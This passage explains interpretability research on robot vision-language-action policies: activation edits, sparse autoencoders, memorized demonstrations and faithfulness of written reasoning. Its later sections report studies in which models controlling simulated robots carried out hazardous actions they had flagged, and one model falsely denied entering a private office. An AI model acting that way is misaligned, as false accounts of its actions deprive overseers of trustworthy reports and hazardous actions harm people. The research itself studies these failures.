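The arithmetic makes this clear, since the action expert produces each movement by subtracting its predictions from random noise. Suppose the recorded run started from noise ω_A and produced the movement a_A. Its activations lead the expert to subtract ω_A − a_A in total. If the new run starts from noise ω_B, the output is

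ω_B − (ω_A − a_A) = a_A + (ω_B − ω_A).

When both runs start from the same noise, this is exactly a_A. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. On the real arm, they reused the recorded noise to remove the extra term, so the arm was in effect replaying recorded commands.

A robot that followed objects perfectly would behave the same way under this test. Suppose the workshop's arm always tracks the basket. If the programmers record its final activations with the basket at 60 centimetres and inject them with the basket at 90, the arm still drops the can at 60. The edit is more like the changes to MolmoBot's gripper command, which set the output directly, than the changes to its encoded wrist angle, for which the robot compensated.

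The experiment shows that by those two layers, the network has already turned whatever information it holds about the toy into particular movements, and that nothing later corrects them if the toy is somewhere else. A programmer who wants to change which object the robot goes for should edit an earlier layer.

Grant and colleagues report that the arm reached the displaced object when they gave it the original instruction without injecting anything. So the intact policy used the object's position rather than going to a memorised place, at least for displacements of 10 to 15 centimetres. This is compatible with the earlier tests on LIBERO, in which π0.5 succeeded with small displacements and failed with large ones.

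Some of the supporting evidence has the same limitation. The researchers fine-tuned versions of π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and injection controlled all three equally well. That would be surprising for memorised movements, but it is expected from overwriting the last layers of any competent policy. The result of a weaker intervention is harder to dismiss. When the researchers mixed recorded and live activations in equal parts, 34 of 35 rollouts still followed the recorded task. But this too shows only how strongly those layers control the arm, not how the policy normally computes their contents.

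### Supplying a goal without an instruction

Edits to π0.5's backbone leave more of the network free to respond to the scene. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then calculated the difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler, and added it at layer 2 as a single direction.

π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts with the filler alone and in 113 with the edit. It completed the task in 6 rollouts with a random direction of the same size, 2 with a direction taken from a different task, and 139 with the real instruction.

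This is good evidence that the policy uses the goal encoded in its early backbone layers, since changing it changes what the robot does. Edits at layer 5 also worked, but a first attempt at layers 9 and 13 did not. Yet probes on π0.5's late layers could distinguish different kinds of instruction with more than 99% accuracy. The network apparently uses the goal early, and its later layers still encode information about the goal that no longer determines the robot's choice. A programmer who probed only the late layers would find the goal there and might edit it with no effect.

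The researchers did not test whether the edit could override a conflicting instruction. They could also have tested their claim about positions by using the edit to supply the goal and then moving the object. The later layers would still receive the current images, so an arm that went to the old position would be much better evidence that the policy had memorised that position.

### Changing speed and direction

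Programmers can also alter how a robot moves without replacing its goal. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this by changing individual neurons in OpenVLA. Part of each transformer layer computes a sum

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ,

where each w is a list of weights and each f is an activation. Because the lists have the same form as the network's final output, researchers can convert each one into the words it makes most likely. Some correspond to words about speed or direction.

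Häon and colleagues set the activations of 10 or 20 neurons associated with "fast" or "slow" to a constant while a simulated robot worked. The gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, but the difference varied widely with the settings and was close to zero in at least one. Activating neurons associated with "up" in late layers raised the gripper much more than activating those in early layers. They report that the method also worked on a real arm controlled by a version of π0 that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations with unlabelled differences in speed and height.

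The results show that the meanings of words can affect a robot's movements even though its robot training included no explanation of what "fast" means for an arm. They don't show that the robot normally uses these neurons to control its speed, because the researchers forced the neurons to fixed values, which may be unlike anything that happens in ordinary operation. To show normal use, they would need to find a situation in which the robot slows down by itself, such as near a fragile object, then switch off the "slow" neurons and see whether it still slows down.

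### Information that the output leaves out

If a robot holds useful information but does not act on it, a second network might be able to use it to improve the robot's movements. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReRead* on three existing policies, without changing their weights. They trained a second network, the corrector, to adjust each movement the policy proposed. The corrector received the proposed movement, the robot's joint state and some of the numbers that the policy's attention layers had computed, from the current decision and the two before it. It did not receive camera images.

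Su and colleagues divide a policy's error into two parts. Let a* be the demonstrated movement, a₀ the policy's own, and m the best prediction that anyone could make from what the corrector reads. On average,

|a* − a₀|² = |a* − m|² + |m − a₀|².

The first term on the right is the error due to missing information. The second is the error due to not fully using the available information. Nobody knows m, but any error that a corrector removes must belong to the second term, so the amount a trained corrector removes is a lower limit on that term.

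On demonstrations it had not seen, the corrector removed 61% of the error of Fast-WAM, the policy also used in the instruction swaps, by reading the policy's current activations. It removed 92% when it also read the activations from the two previous decisions. On the 11 hardest of RoboTwin's 50 tasks, the full corrector raised success from 30% to 43% for π0.5, from 50% to 73% for a VLA called LingBot-VLA, and from 73% to 81% for Fast-WAM. Adding four image-recognition networks did not improve the results further, so poor vision was probably not the main problem.

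How much of this did the policy already hold when it chose its movement? Further tests with Fast-WAM, each with 550 rollouts, help to separate the possibilities:

| What the corrector could read | Success on the 11 hardest tasks |
|---|---|
| No corrector | 73.5% |
| No stored activations | 75.8% |
| Current activations | 78.5% |
| Current and two previous sets | 81.5% |

The gap between the second and third rows is only 15 rollouts, which could easily be chance. The current activations reduced the error on recorded demonstrations, but their benefit to the working robot is uncertain. The corrector also has 199 million weights and learned from demonstrations of all 50 tasks so, like a powerful probe, it may have derived information that the policy had not.

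The benefit of earlier activations is clearest in a task where the robot must pick up a bottle, put it back in the same place, open its gripper and withdraw. The camera images look much the same before and after the robot moves the bottle. Fast-WAM succeeded in 2% of simulated trials and none on a real robot, while the corrected version succeeded in 50% of simulated trials and 36% of real ones. When Su and colleagues gave the corrector past activations from the opposite stage of the task, its movements shifted towards those for that stage in all seven scenes they tested.

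But the unmodified policy discards those activations after each decision, so when it has to decide whether to grasp the bottle or withdraw, it no longer has the information it needs. A programmer would fix that by giving the robot a memory. If the robot had the information but didn't use it, the programmer would instead retrain the part that turns information into movement.

### Policies fine-tuned on small datasets

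Most of the policies in these experiments had been fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, with a few dozen demonstrations of each. When every demonstration in a scene involves the same object, a policy can reproduce them all without using the object's name, just as the workshop's arm can reproduce 200 demonstrations without using the basket's position.

*Encoded but Not in Control* presents evidence that fine-tuning changed how π0.5 represents the instruction. Before fine-tuning, the model's activations for the instruction grouped mainly by the object named. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. When the researchers split each layer's activations into 12 components, every component from layer 2 onwards depended more on the scene and less on the named object than before fine-tuning.

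However, they compared only the activations before and after fine-tuning, and did not measure how often the original π0.5 followed a changed instruction. We therefore cannot infer from the failures how a VLA with broader training would behave. The results from LIBERO-Goal suggest that the variety of instructions matters more than the number of demonstrations, since policies trained there on the usual 50 demonstrations per task learned to depend on the instruction. If the workshop's programmers want the arm to respond to the basket they name, they could put two baskets on the bench and demonstrate the task with each.

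## Does the robot replay its training examples or apply general skills?

A policy could reproduce its demonstrations by storing the demonstrated movements and picking one for each situation, or by computing a suitable movement from what the cameras show. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that diffusion policies, a common type of robot policy, store and pick movements when they learn from few demonstrations. If so, such a policy is a lookup table, like the one with a row for mugs and another for bowls, except that its rows are spread over a network's weights.

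### Grasping a cup after 30 demonstrations

Like π0.5's action expert, a diffusion policy produces a short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. These policies typically have over 100 million weights but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers train them until the error is low on the training data and high on other data. In most machine learning, this pattern, known as overfitting, suggests that a network will do badly in use. Diffusion policies work well despite it, and He and colleagues investigated why.

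They trained one to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations. The cup was in a different place in each demonstration, and the places were evenly spaced over the table except for an empty square in the middle. They then put the cup between the demonstrated places, slid it through the empty square, and slid it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests they added objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

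If the policy computes its movements from the cup's position, a cup halfway between two demonstrated places should produce a path about halfway between the two demonstrated paths. To measure this, the researchers defined a similarity score,

S = 1 − d₁/d₁₂,

where d₁ is the average distance between the robot's path and the closest demonstrated path, and d₁₂ is the distance between that demonstrated path and the next closest. If the robot stays 1 centimetre from the closest demonstration, and the next one is 10 centimetres from that, the score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. An exact copy scores 1 and a path halfway between the two scores 0.5.

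The scores were close to 1 when the cup stood in a demonstrated place, even when the researchers added distracting objects. When the cup stood between demonstrated places, the robot closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations. Even when given a picture of a cat or dog, it carried out a movement from its training data. Unfamiliar images tended to produce the same one or two demonstrated movements.

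The cat and dog results are the most striking, but the cups placed between demonstrated positions are better evidence because the two hypotheses predict different paths there. A cat picture shows no cup, so a policy that computes movements from the cup's position would have no position to use and might also produce some typical grasp. The score also measures only copying, so a robot that perfectly repeats the wrong grasp scores 1. He and colleagues do not claim that the recalled movements were the right ones.

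### An explicit lookup table

If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, an actual table should control the robot about as well. The researchers built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small network turns the camera images into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for altered copies of the same image and dissimilar lists for different images. The table stores the list for every frame of every demonstration, along with the demonstration's number and the frame's position in it. While the robot works, the software computes the list for the current images, finds the most similar stored list and has the robot perform the movements that go with it.

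Both ALT and the diffusion policy succeeded in every trial with the cup in a position used in the demonstrations. A simpler table that compared images pixel by pixel succeeded in 63% of these trials. ALT needed about 0.009 seconds to choose a movement and 45.5 megabytes of storage, while the diffusion policy needed 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes.

ALT can also flag unfamiliar inputs. If the best match falls below a chosen similarity threshold, the robot switches to a safe fallback instead of acting. In one version of ALT, a threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven unfamiliar test scenes. Lowering it to 0.75 flagged only two, and ALT picked the correct demonstration in the other five. A strict threshold may therefore stop the robot unnecessarily, for example because of a harmless shadow.

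The main advantage for programmers is that they can trace every movement to a demonstration. If the workshop's arm used such a table and dropped a can, the programmers might find in the log that it had been playing demonstration 17 from frame 42, and they could watch that recording. They would still not know why the software had matched the current images to that frame, because the network that compares images is also learned.

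ALT's success does not prove that diffusion policies work the same way. In *Much Ado About Noising* (2026), Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues matched the performance of a closely related type of policy with a much simpler network that predicts movements in two steps. The evidence for the lookup hypothesis is the copied paths.

### Listing what a network contains

He and colleagues could compare each path with all 30 demonstrations. Programmers who want to know whether a large VLA has memorized its training data can instead look for signs of memorization in its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidates without requiring programmers to name a fact first, as they must with a probe.

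An SAE rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of a few fixed patterns, called features. Leaving out some steps that rescale the numbers, it calculates

z = TopK(W_enc x), and then x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The first formula scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second multiplies each feature's pattern d by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts W_enc and the patterns to minimise |x − x̂|², the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. The robot's own weights stay the same.

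Suppose a layer has two activations, and an SAE has learned the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It scores each pattern by multiplying each of the pattern's numbers by the matching activation and adding the products. It can keep only one pattern at a time. For the activations (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so it keeps the third pattern and reconstructs 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For the activations (3, 0), the scores are 3, 0 and 1.8, so it keeps the first pattern and reconstructs 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0).

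The programmers try to name the features only afterward. If the third one is active whenever the gripper closes, they may label it "grasping". If another is active only when a red mug is in view, they have found a feature they might never have thought to probe for.

### General and memorized features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, applied SAEs to π0.5 and OpenVLA. For each layer of π0.5's backbone, the SAE had 2,048 features, of which at most 100 could be active at once. The researchers call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as grasping an object, in many different recordings, and memorized if it is tied to one recording, one scene or a narrow variant of a task.

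To sort thousands of features, they computed several measures for each. Coverage is the share of recordings in which the feature is active at least once. The onset count is how many times it switches on in a recording, averaged over the recordings in which it is active. Suppose that in 190 of the workshop's 200 recordings, a feature switches on when the gripper closes on the can and again when it lets go. Its coverage is 0.95 and its onset count is 2. A feature that stays on throughout one recording and is never active elsewhere has a coverage of 0.005 and an onset count of 1.

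The researchers labelled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand and fitted a formula that estimates the probability that a feature is general. For LIBERO, the formula is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where o is the onset count, c the coverage, a the feature's typical peak strength, and r the typical length of an activation as a fraction of the recording. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. They repeated the procedure for DROID, a dataset of a real robot arm working in many different places, and got a formula with different numbers.

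| Model | Recordings analysed | Features | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 | DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

These percentages depend heavily on the formulas. For example, a feature that switches on exactly once in every recording, when the object lands in its destination, is about as general as a feature can be. If its peak strength is 0.5 and its length is 0.1, the LIBERO formula gives it a 43% chance of being general and so counts it as memorized, while the DROID formula gives it 80%. Swann and colleagues acknowledge such misclassifications and advise readers to compare the proportions between datasets rather than treat each one as accurate. Even that comparison is uncertain because the formulas differ.

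The labelled examples don't rule out large errors either. The LIBERO formula classified all 30 correctly when the researchers tested it on each one in turn, but by the formula for clean records, its error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. That is more than the share of features it classified as general. The researchers had also left ambiguous features out of the labelled set.

The individual general features are more convincing than the totals. One feature in π0.5 switched on at each grasp and placement, so it switched on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another, found on DROID, switched on at transitions between stages of a task. In a recording with eight bottles, it switched on 16 times, each time as a bottle or the destination plate came into the wrist camera's view.

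### Steering with single features

To test what such features do, Swann and colleagues added a feature's pattern to π0.5's activations while a simulated robot worked:

x′ = x + αd,

where α sets the strength. This is a gentler intervention than injecting another task's activations, because the live activations remain in place.

One feature was normally active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When the researchers kept adding its pattern, the robot moved to the object and hovered over it without picking it up. Another feature was normally active while the robot carried an object. When they added that pattern instead, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket aside. Each feature had its effect in three different tasks, which is good evidence that the features' influence on behaviour isn't tied to one scene.

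Memorized features had less consistent effects. Some pushed the arm in a particular direction, while others seemed to make it repeat memorized behaviour. Many features with a clear interpretation had weak or unpredictable effects, so a feature's name is not a reliable guide to what changing the feature will do.

The researchers also tracked features while fine-tuning π0.5 on DROID. With more training, the average feature was active in fewer recordings and stayed on for longer, and they associate both changes with memorization. Knowledge insulation, which shields the backbone from the action expert's corrections as in π0.7, seemed to reverse this. The median probability that a feature was general was 0.206 with shielding and between 0.179 and 0.190 without it. This difference is small, and the researchers say a more rigorous test is needed. Physical Intelligence had used the same technique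 on both versions of π0.5 in the table above, so shielding does not stop most features from being classified as memorized.

### When a good reconstruction breaks the robot

If an SAE captures everything important in a layer, the robot should work just as well with x̂ in place of x. Grant and colleagues tried this with π0.5, using SAEs that averaged the activations over the 50 movements the action expert plans at a time. The reconstructions explained over 95% of the variance in those averages, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

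For example, suppose one activation switches between −10 and 10 depending on the scene, and another switches between −1 and 1 to open or close the gripper. Their variances are 100 and 1. An SAE that reproduces the first perfectly and always sets the second to zero explains 100/101, or 99%, of the variance, but it loses the command to the gripper. In π0.5, averaging removed the differences between one planned movement and the next. With SAEs that treated each planned movement separately, π0.5 still succeeded about 81% of the time.

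In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) also avoided averaging, and π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% when running on the reconstructions from each layer they tested. But in one of OpenVLA's middle layers, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, yet success fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA outputs movements as numbered steps, as RT-2 did, so a tiny error in the activations can change which step it outputs. Programmers should therefore run the robot on an SAE's reconstructions before relying on its list.

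Removing features one at a time doesn't reliably show what they do either. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, depending on the model. They take this to mean that several features carry the same concept, so the others can make up for a missing one. Jin and colleagues found that removing a single feature from π0.5's backbone changed the success rate by less than 3 points on average. In the action expert, removing almost any highly active feature reduced success to nearly zero, which also makes it hard to tell what each feature does.

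### Different lists from the same network

SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different features. Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs on the same layer of π0.5 and found that the most active features in a sample recording recurred across the SAEs with similar timing. Jin and colleagues compared the five features they ranked as most important in each SAE and found that at most two matched between any two SAEs.

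*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether matching features from different SAEs do the same thing. Li worked with image-recognition networks, not robots, but one of them belongs to the same family as the image encoder in π0.5. Li paired each feature with the most similar one from another SAE, removed each in turn, and compared the changes in the network's output. Li counted the two removals as equivalent if their effects differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed this test, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners.

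So some features reflect the network, while others depend on the particular SAE. Programmers who count the memorized features in one SAE could get a different list, and a different count, from another SAE trained on the same network.

The form of the feature list can also affect which features look memorized. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary SAE tends to split a continuous quantity, such as the gripper's position, into many features that each cover a small range. Each feature could appear in only a few recordings and so look memorized, even though together they encode something general. The study instead groups numbers into blocks of three and treats each block as one feature, which can follow a curve through the activations. In one example, a single block represented both sides of a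 gripper as it opened and closed, whereas an ordinary SAE used a separate feature for each side.

### Starting from events

Swann and colleagues found their general features by looking through activations and then checking the video. Jin and colleagues instead began by picking out key moments from the gripper's path alone. They found the fewest points that closely reproduce the path when joined by straight lines, which tend to fall where the gripper changes course, for example to grasp or release something. They then grouped similar moments from different rollouts into events and ranked every feature by how sharply its activation changed at those events. This method doesn't require anyone to label features by hand, and the choice of events can't be biased towards the features the SAE found.

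For OpenVLA, the ranking identified features that mattered. Removing one of the top five lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Removing one of the most active features lowered it by only about 4 points, and removing a random one had no measurable effect. For π0.5, the ranking did no better than choosing features by activity or at random, because removing a single feature had almost no effect in the backbone and caused almost total failure in the action expert.

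The features it found were not specific to particular events in particular tasks. Removing a feature selected for one task lowered OpenVLA's success by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 points on a different one. This suggests that the features belong to skills shared across tasks, such as reaching and grasping, which is some evidence that the robot does not only replay its training examples.

It is less clear that the SAE was needed to find them. In a gentler test on π0.5's action expert, the researchers weakened the selected feature and compared this with equally large changes in other directions. Success fell from 99% to 77% with the SAE feature, to 79.5% with a direction from principal component analysis (a much older method), and to 89% with a random direction.

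Changing a feature's strength can also alter a movement without spoiling the task. Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in π0.5's action expert by half, and a simulated robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher than usual while still succeeding in all 30 trials. However, they had picked that feature at random, and the ranking did not reliably show which feature to adjust for a desired change. The method also misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping out.

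### Is memorization only a problem of small datasets?

One objection is that a network with 100 million weights and only 30 demonstrations will almost inevitably memorize them, so its behavior is not evidence about models trained on far more data. He and colleagues support part of this objection with a toy experiment, in which they trained a network with 9.5 million weights to generate points on the outline of a star. When trained on 20 example points, the network reproduced almost exactly those 20, but when trained on 100,000, it filled in the whole outline.

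Their later conference paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares three policies trained on the same robot data. The diffusion policy again repeated demonstrated movements. GR00T, a VLA already trained on much other data, produced movements between the demonstrated ones and handled unfamiliar images well. In slides for the same conference, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behaviour with unfamiliar images as a mixture of interpolation and memorization. Earlier training therefore seems to reduce replay but not eliminate it.

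The third policy, called ACT, does not fit the objection. It had no earlier training and learned from the same small dataset, but it also produced movements between the demonstrated ones. So the amount of data cannot be the only cause, and the type of network must matter too. ACT also performed worse on unfamiliar images than the diffusion policy did. Unlike a policy that always falls back on a demonstrated movement, one that computes new movements can produce bad ones that no person ever made.

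Larger datasets don't remove memorization completely either. In research cited by He and colleagues, up to 2% of the images produced by generators trained on enormous datasets duplicated training images.

Some results from VLAs are hard to explain as replay. In the study of multi-dimensional featurizers, researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then edited the activations for that object's name to represent a different object. They moved the objects and the basket to random positions for each trial. The robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. When the researchers used ordinary SAE features for the edit, the robot completed the task in 45 of 60 trials. A single stored path could not have reached objects in random places, so the robot must have combined the new goal with what it saw.

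### From recall to generalization by degrees

Even an explicit lookup table generalizes to some extent. It finds the stored image most like the current one, so it can produce a sensible movement for a cup in a place nobody demonstrated. By repeating this search after each short sequence of movements, it can also join pieces of several demonstrations into a path that none of them contained. When a person coached π0.7 through loading an air fryer, the robot may likewise have been performing familiar movements in an unfamiliar order.

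The robot's movements can also lie anywhere between copying and computing. Suppose the workshop's programmers demonstrate the task with the basket at 60 centimetres and at 100, then test it at 70. Suppose also that the arm lets go at a weighted average of the two demonstrated release points, with each weight proportional to e^(−distance/h), where distance is how far the basket is from its position in that demonstration. The value of h sets how quickly a demonstration loses influence with distance.

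| h | Weight of the 60 cm demonstration | Arm lets go at | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 98% | 60.7 cm | 0.98 |
| 20 cm | 73% | 70.8 cm | 0.73 |

With h at 5, the arm practically replays the nearest demonstration and misses the basket by more than 9 centimetres. With h at 20, it lets go less than a centimetre from the basket. Both arms use the same formula and the same two demonstrations, and there is no distinct change at any value of h in between.

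A weighted average always lies between the demonstrated points, so neither arm could reach a basket at 120 centimetres. Reaching it requires something closer to a rule, such as letting go wherever the basket is. A policy can also follow such a rule partially. The arm trained in metres moved its release point about 26 centimetres for every metre the basket moved.

The difference matters more when the demonstrations are farther apart. If the programmers demonstrated the task at every centimetre from 60 to 100, an arm that copied the nearest demonstration would never miss by more than half a centimetre within that range. No test there with an ordinary-sized basket could tell it apart from an arm that computed the release point. To find out which kind of arm they have, the programmers should leave some gaps wider than the basket and test the arm in the middle of those gaps.

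## Can the robot report what it knows?

Programmers need a robot's weights and a lot of time to probe or edit its activations. Asking the robot would be much easier. Robots can produce three kinds of report: an answer to a question, a reason written before a movement, and an explanation that software assembles afterwards from a log or a model of the robot's behaviour.

A report can be accurate about the scene and still be wrong about why the robot acted. If the arm that always lets go at 60 centimetres reports that it let go "because the basket was there", the basket may well have been there, but it did not affect the movement. A report is faithful if it names what led to the behaviour.

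### Asking the robot

Suppose the workshop's arm runs on a VLA that can also answer questions, and a programmer asks where it will let go of the can. It answers, "Over the basket." The backbone generates this answer word by word, while the action expert computes the movement. The two share many activations, but training on demonstrations does not require the words to match the movement. The arm could give the same answer whether it had learned to follow the basket or to go to a fixed point, because most text about cans and baskets would make that answer likely.

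A robot's answer is faithful if it depends on the same information as its movement. When researchers edited MolmoBot's encoded wrist angle, the robot moved as if the false angle were correct. Programmers could make a similar edit to a robot that answers questions. If it also reported the false angle, its answer and its movement would depend on the same encoding. If it reported the true angle, the answer must have come from somewhere else, such as the camera image.

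### What models answer and what they do

General-purpose models can both answer questions about a situation and control a robot in it, so researchers can compare their answers with their actions. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which the scene makes a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. In one, a person asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The models faced each task in six settings. At one end of the range, they answered a written question about what an imagined robot should do, and at the other, they controlled a simulated arm. The information that revealed the hazard was available in every setting. When a model declined, a scripted operator urged it up to three times to go ahead.

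The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of the written cases and carried it out in 47% of the simulations. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% across the settings, and two GPT models never exceeded 10%. *SayDo* tests instructions that are harmless in themselves. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) makes a similar comparison for openly harmful instructions, such as a request to stab a doll, and includes trials on a real two-armed robot.

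Anthropic's models did worse in a study from its fellows programme. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the hypotheticals, but in the simulator they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

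These figures show that a model's answer to "what would you do?" can be a poor predictor of what it does. They do not estimate how often such failures would happen in a real home or office, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring them out.

### Three ways to fail

A robot that enters a private office may have failed in any of three ways, which call for different repairs. In this illustration, the robot enters the office every time:

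| Failure | What the model took to be happening | What it tells people afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| To perceive | It was still in the corridor | It stayed out |
| To apply a rule | It was entering a private office | It went in |
| To report truthfully | It was entering a private office | It stayed out |

The robots in the top and bottom rows give the same answer, but only the one in the bottom row is being dishonest. To tell them apart, programmers need to know where the robot went, what the model took to be happening, and what it told people. A simulator records the robot's position exactly, but researchers usually have to rely on the model's written reasoning to learn how it interpreted events.

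The denials in 62 simulations were false reports by this standard. A model that only suspected it had gone in should have answered that it wasn't sure. The knife handover is harder to classify from the outcome alone, since a model might have mistaken the knife for something else or not considered who was asking.

In *SayDo*, most failures seem to have occurred because the model didn't apply what it had recognised. In 73% of the episodes that ended in a hazardous action, the model had flagged the hazard beforehand. The figure was 90% when models gave a single answer, but only 55% when they controlled the robot step by step. In another 32% of the unsafe step-by-step episodes, the model never mentioned the hazard. It may have missed the hazard, or noticed it without writing it down. Alt also points out that the labelling software had less text to work with in the step-by-step settings.

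### Writing reasons before moving

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before each movement. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced this technique, called embodied chain-of-thought. Demonstrations contain no reasoning, so the researchers used other pretrained models to add text to existing recordings, describing the plan, the current subtask, the next motion and the objects in view. They then trained a VLA to produce this text followed directly by the movement. Writing the extra text slows the robot down.

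Where the text comes from affects how faithful it is. The VLA learns to write what other software would have written about a similar recording. The person who steered the arm may have had quite different reasons, or none they could have put into words.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind brought the technique to a commercial model, Gemini Robotics 1.5. In the company's example, a robot sorting laundry by colour first works out in words that white clothes go in one bin and the rest in another, then that it should pick up a red sweater, and then that it should pull the sweater closer.

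*ARC*, a method published anonymously in 2026, uses software to add reasons to existing demonstrations on a larger scale, labelling 1.2 million frames from about 75,000 demonstrations. Each label describes the current state, a cause, a possible consequence and the intended effect, then states the next action, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. After fine-tuning on these labels, π0.5 succeeded in 91.7% of real-robot trials on tasks that require reasoning, up from 9.5%. On RoboLab-120, a broader simulated benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 28.0% to 45.3%.

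While the robot works, though, a separate vision-language model writes these reasons, not π0.5. It watches the camera images and updates the text, about once a second in one example, and π0.5 uses the latest version to choose its movements. The text therefore describes the second model's conclusions, and π0.5 receives it much as it would a detailed instruction. The comparison is also between π0.5 alone and π0.5 with the second model's help, so the jump from 9.5% to 91.7% doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on written reasons.

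*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning improves a policy only when the text the policy learns from is reliable and relevant to the action, and that making the text longer or more explicit does not help by itself.

### Changing the written reason

Even when writing out its reasons improves a robot's performance, the robot may not be acting on them. The decisive test is to change the text before the robot moves and see whether the movement changes to match.

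Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran this test on DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion weights that writes a short passage of reasoning before every ten steps of movement. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, where the camera images do not show which task to do. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 rollouts.

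| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The written reasoning clearly affects what the robot does. With the same wrong instruction, a correct passage raised success from 11.5% to 59.3% and helped in all ten tasks. But if the robot had relied on the passage alone, success in the last row would have been close to 97%. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would fall short of the normal rate by 5 to 15 points, but it fell short by 38.

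Part of the improvement may come from removing a misleading passage rather than from supplying a correct one. The researchers did not test the wrong instruction without any reasoning. An instruction to "turn on" a box of cream cheese still hints at the stove, and the robot might have used that hint more if its reasoning had not repeated the mistake.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and got a very different result. In 100 simulated episodes with the correct instruction, it succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. When they reversed the stated action, for instance from "grasp" to "release", it succeeded 91% of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

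The gripper's movements often did not match the text. About four in five passages described an intention to grasp or release something. During the movements that followed, the fingers moved as described in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. Many of the cases with little or no movement may not be real mismatches, because the arm could still have been on its way to the object or already holding it. The movements in the opposite direction are harder to explain. When the intention was to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

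The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In tests other than LIBERO-Goal, the scene usually shows much of what the task is, and swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered the score of Trinh and colleagues' robot by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues always left the correct instruction in place, and with 100 episodes they could easily have missed an effect of that size. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its written reasoning mainly to identify the task. Once the instruction and the scene have made the task clear, the reasoning has little control over the details.

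Other policies depend more on the text they write. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which researchers paired the written reasoning of a policy called GraspVLA with an instruction for a different task. The policy completed the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. Alpamayo 1.5, a model that drives cars, also changes what it does when its reasoning is corrected. In one scene it had written that it should accelerate because the light was green, although it was turning left and the arrow for its lane was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues substituted a passage about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. Correcting the model's reasoning automatically on difficult simulated drives cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. With the same method, 90% of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what it was holding were correct, up from 69%, but the robot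 completed no more tasks than before.

### How much must pass through the text?

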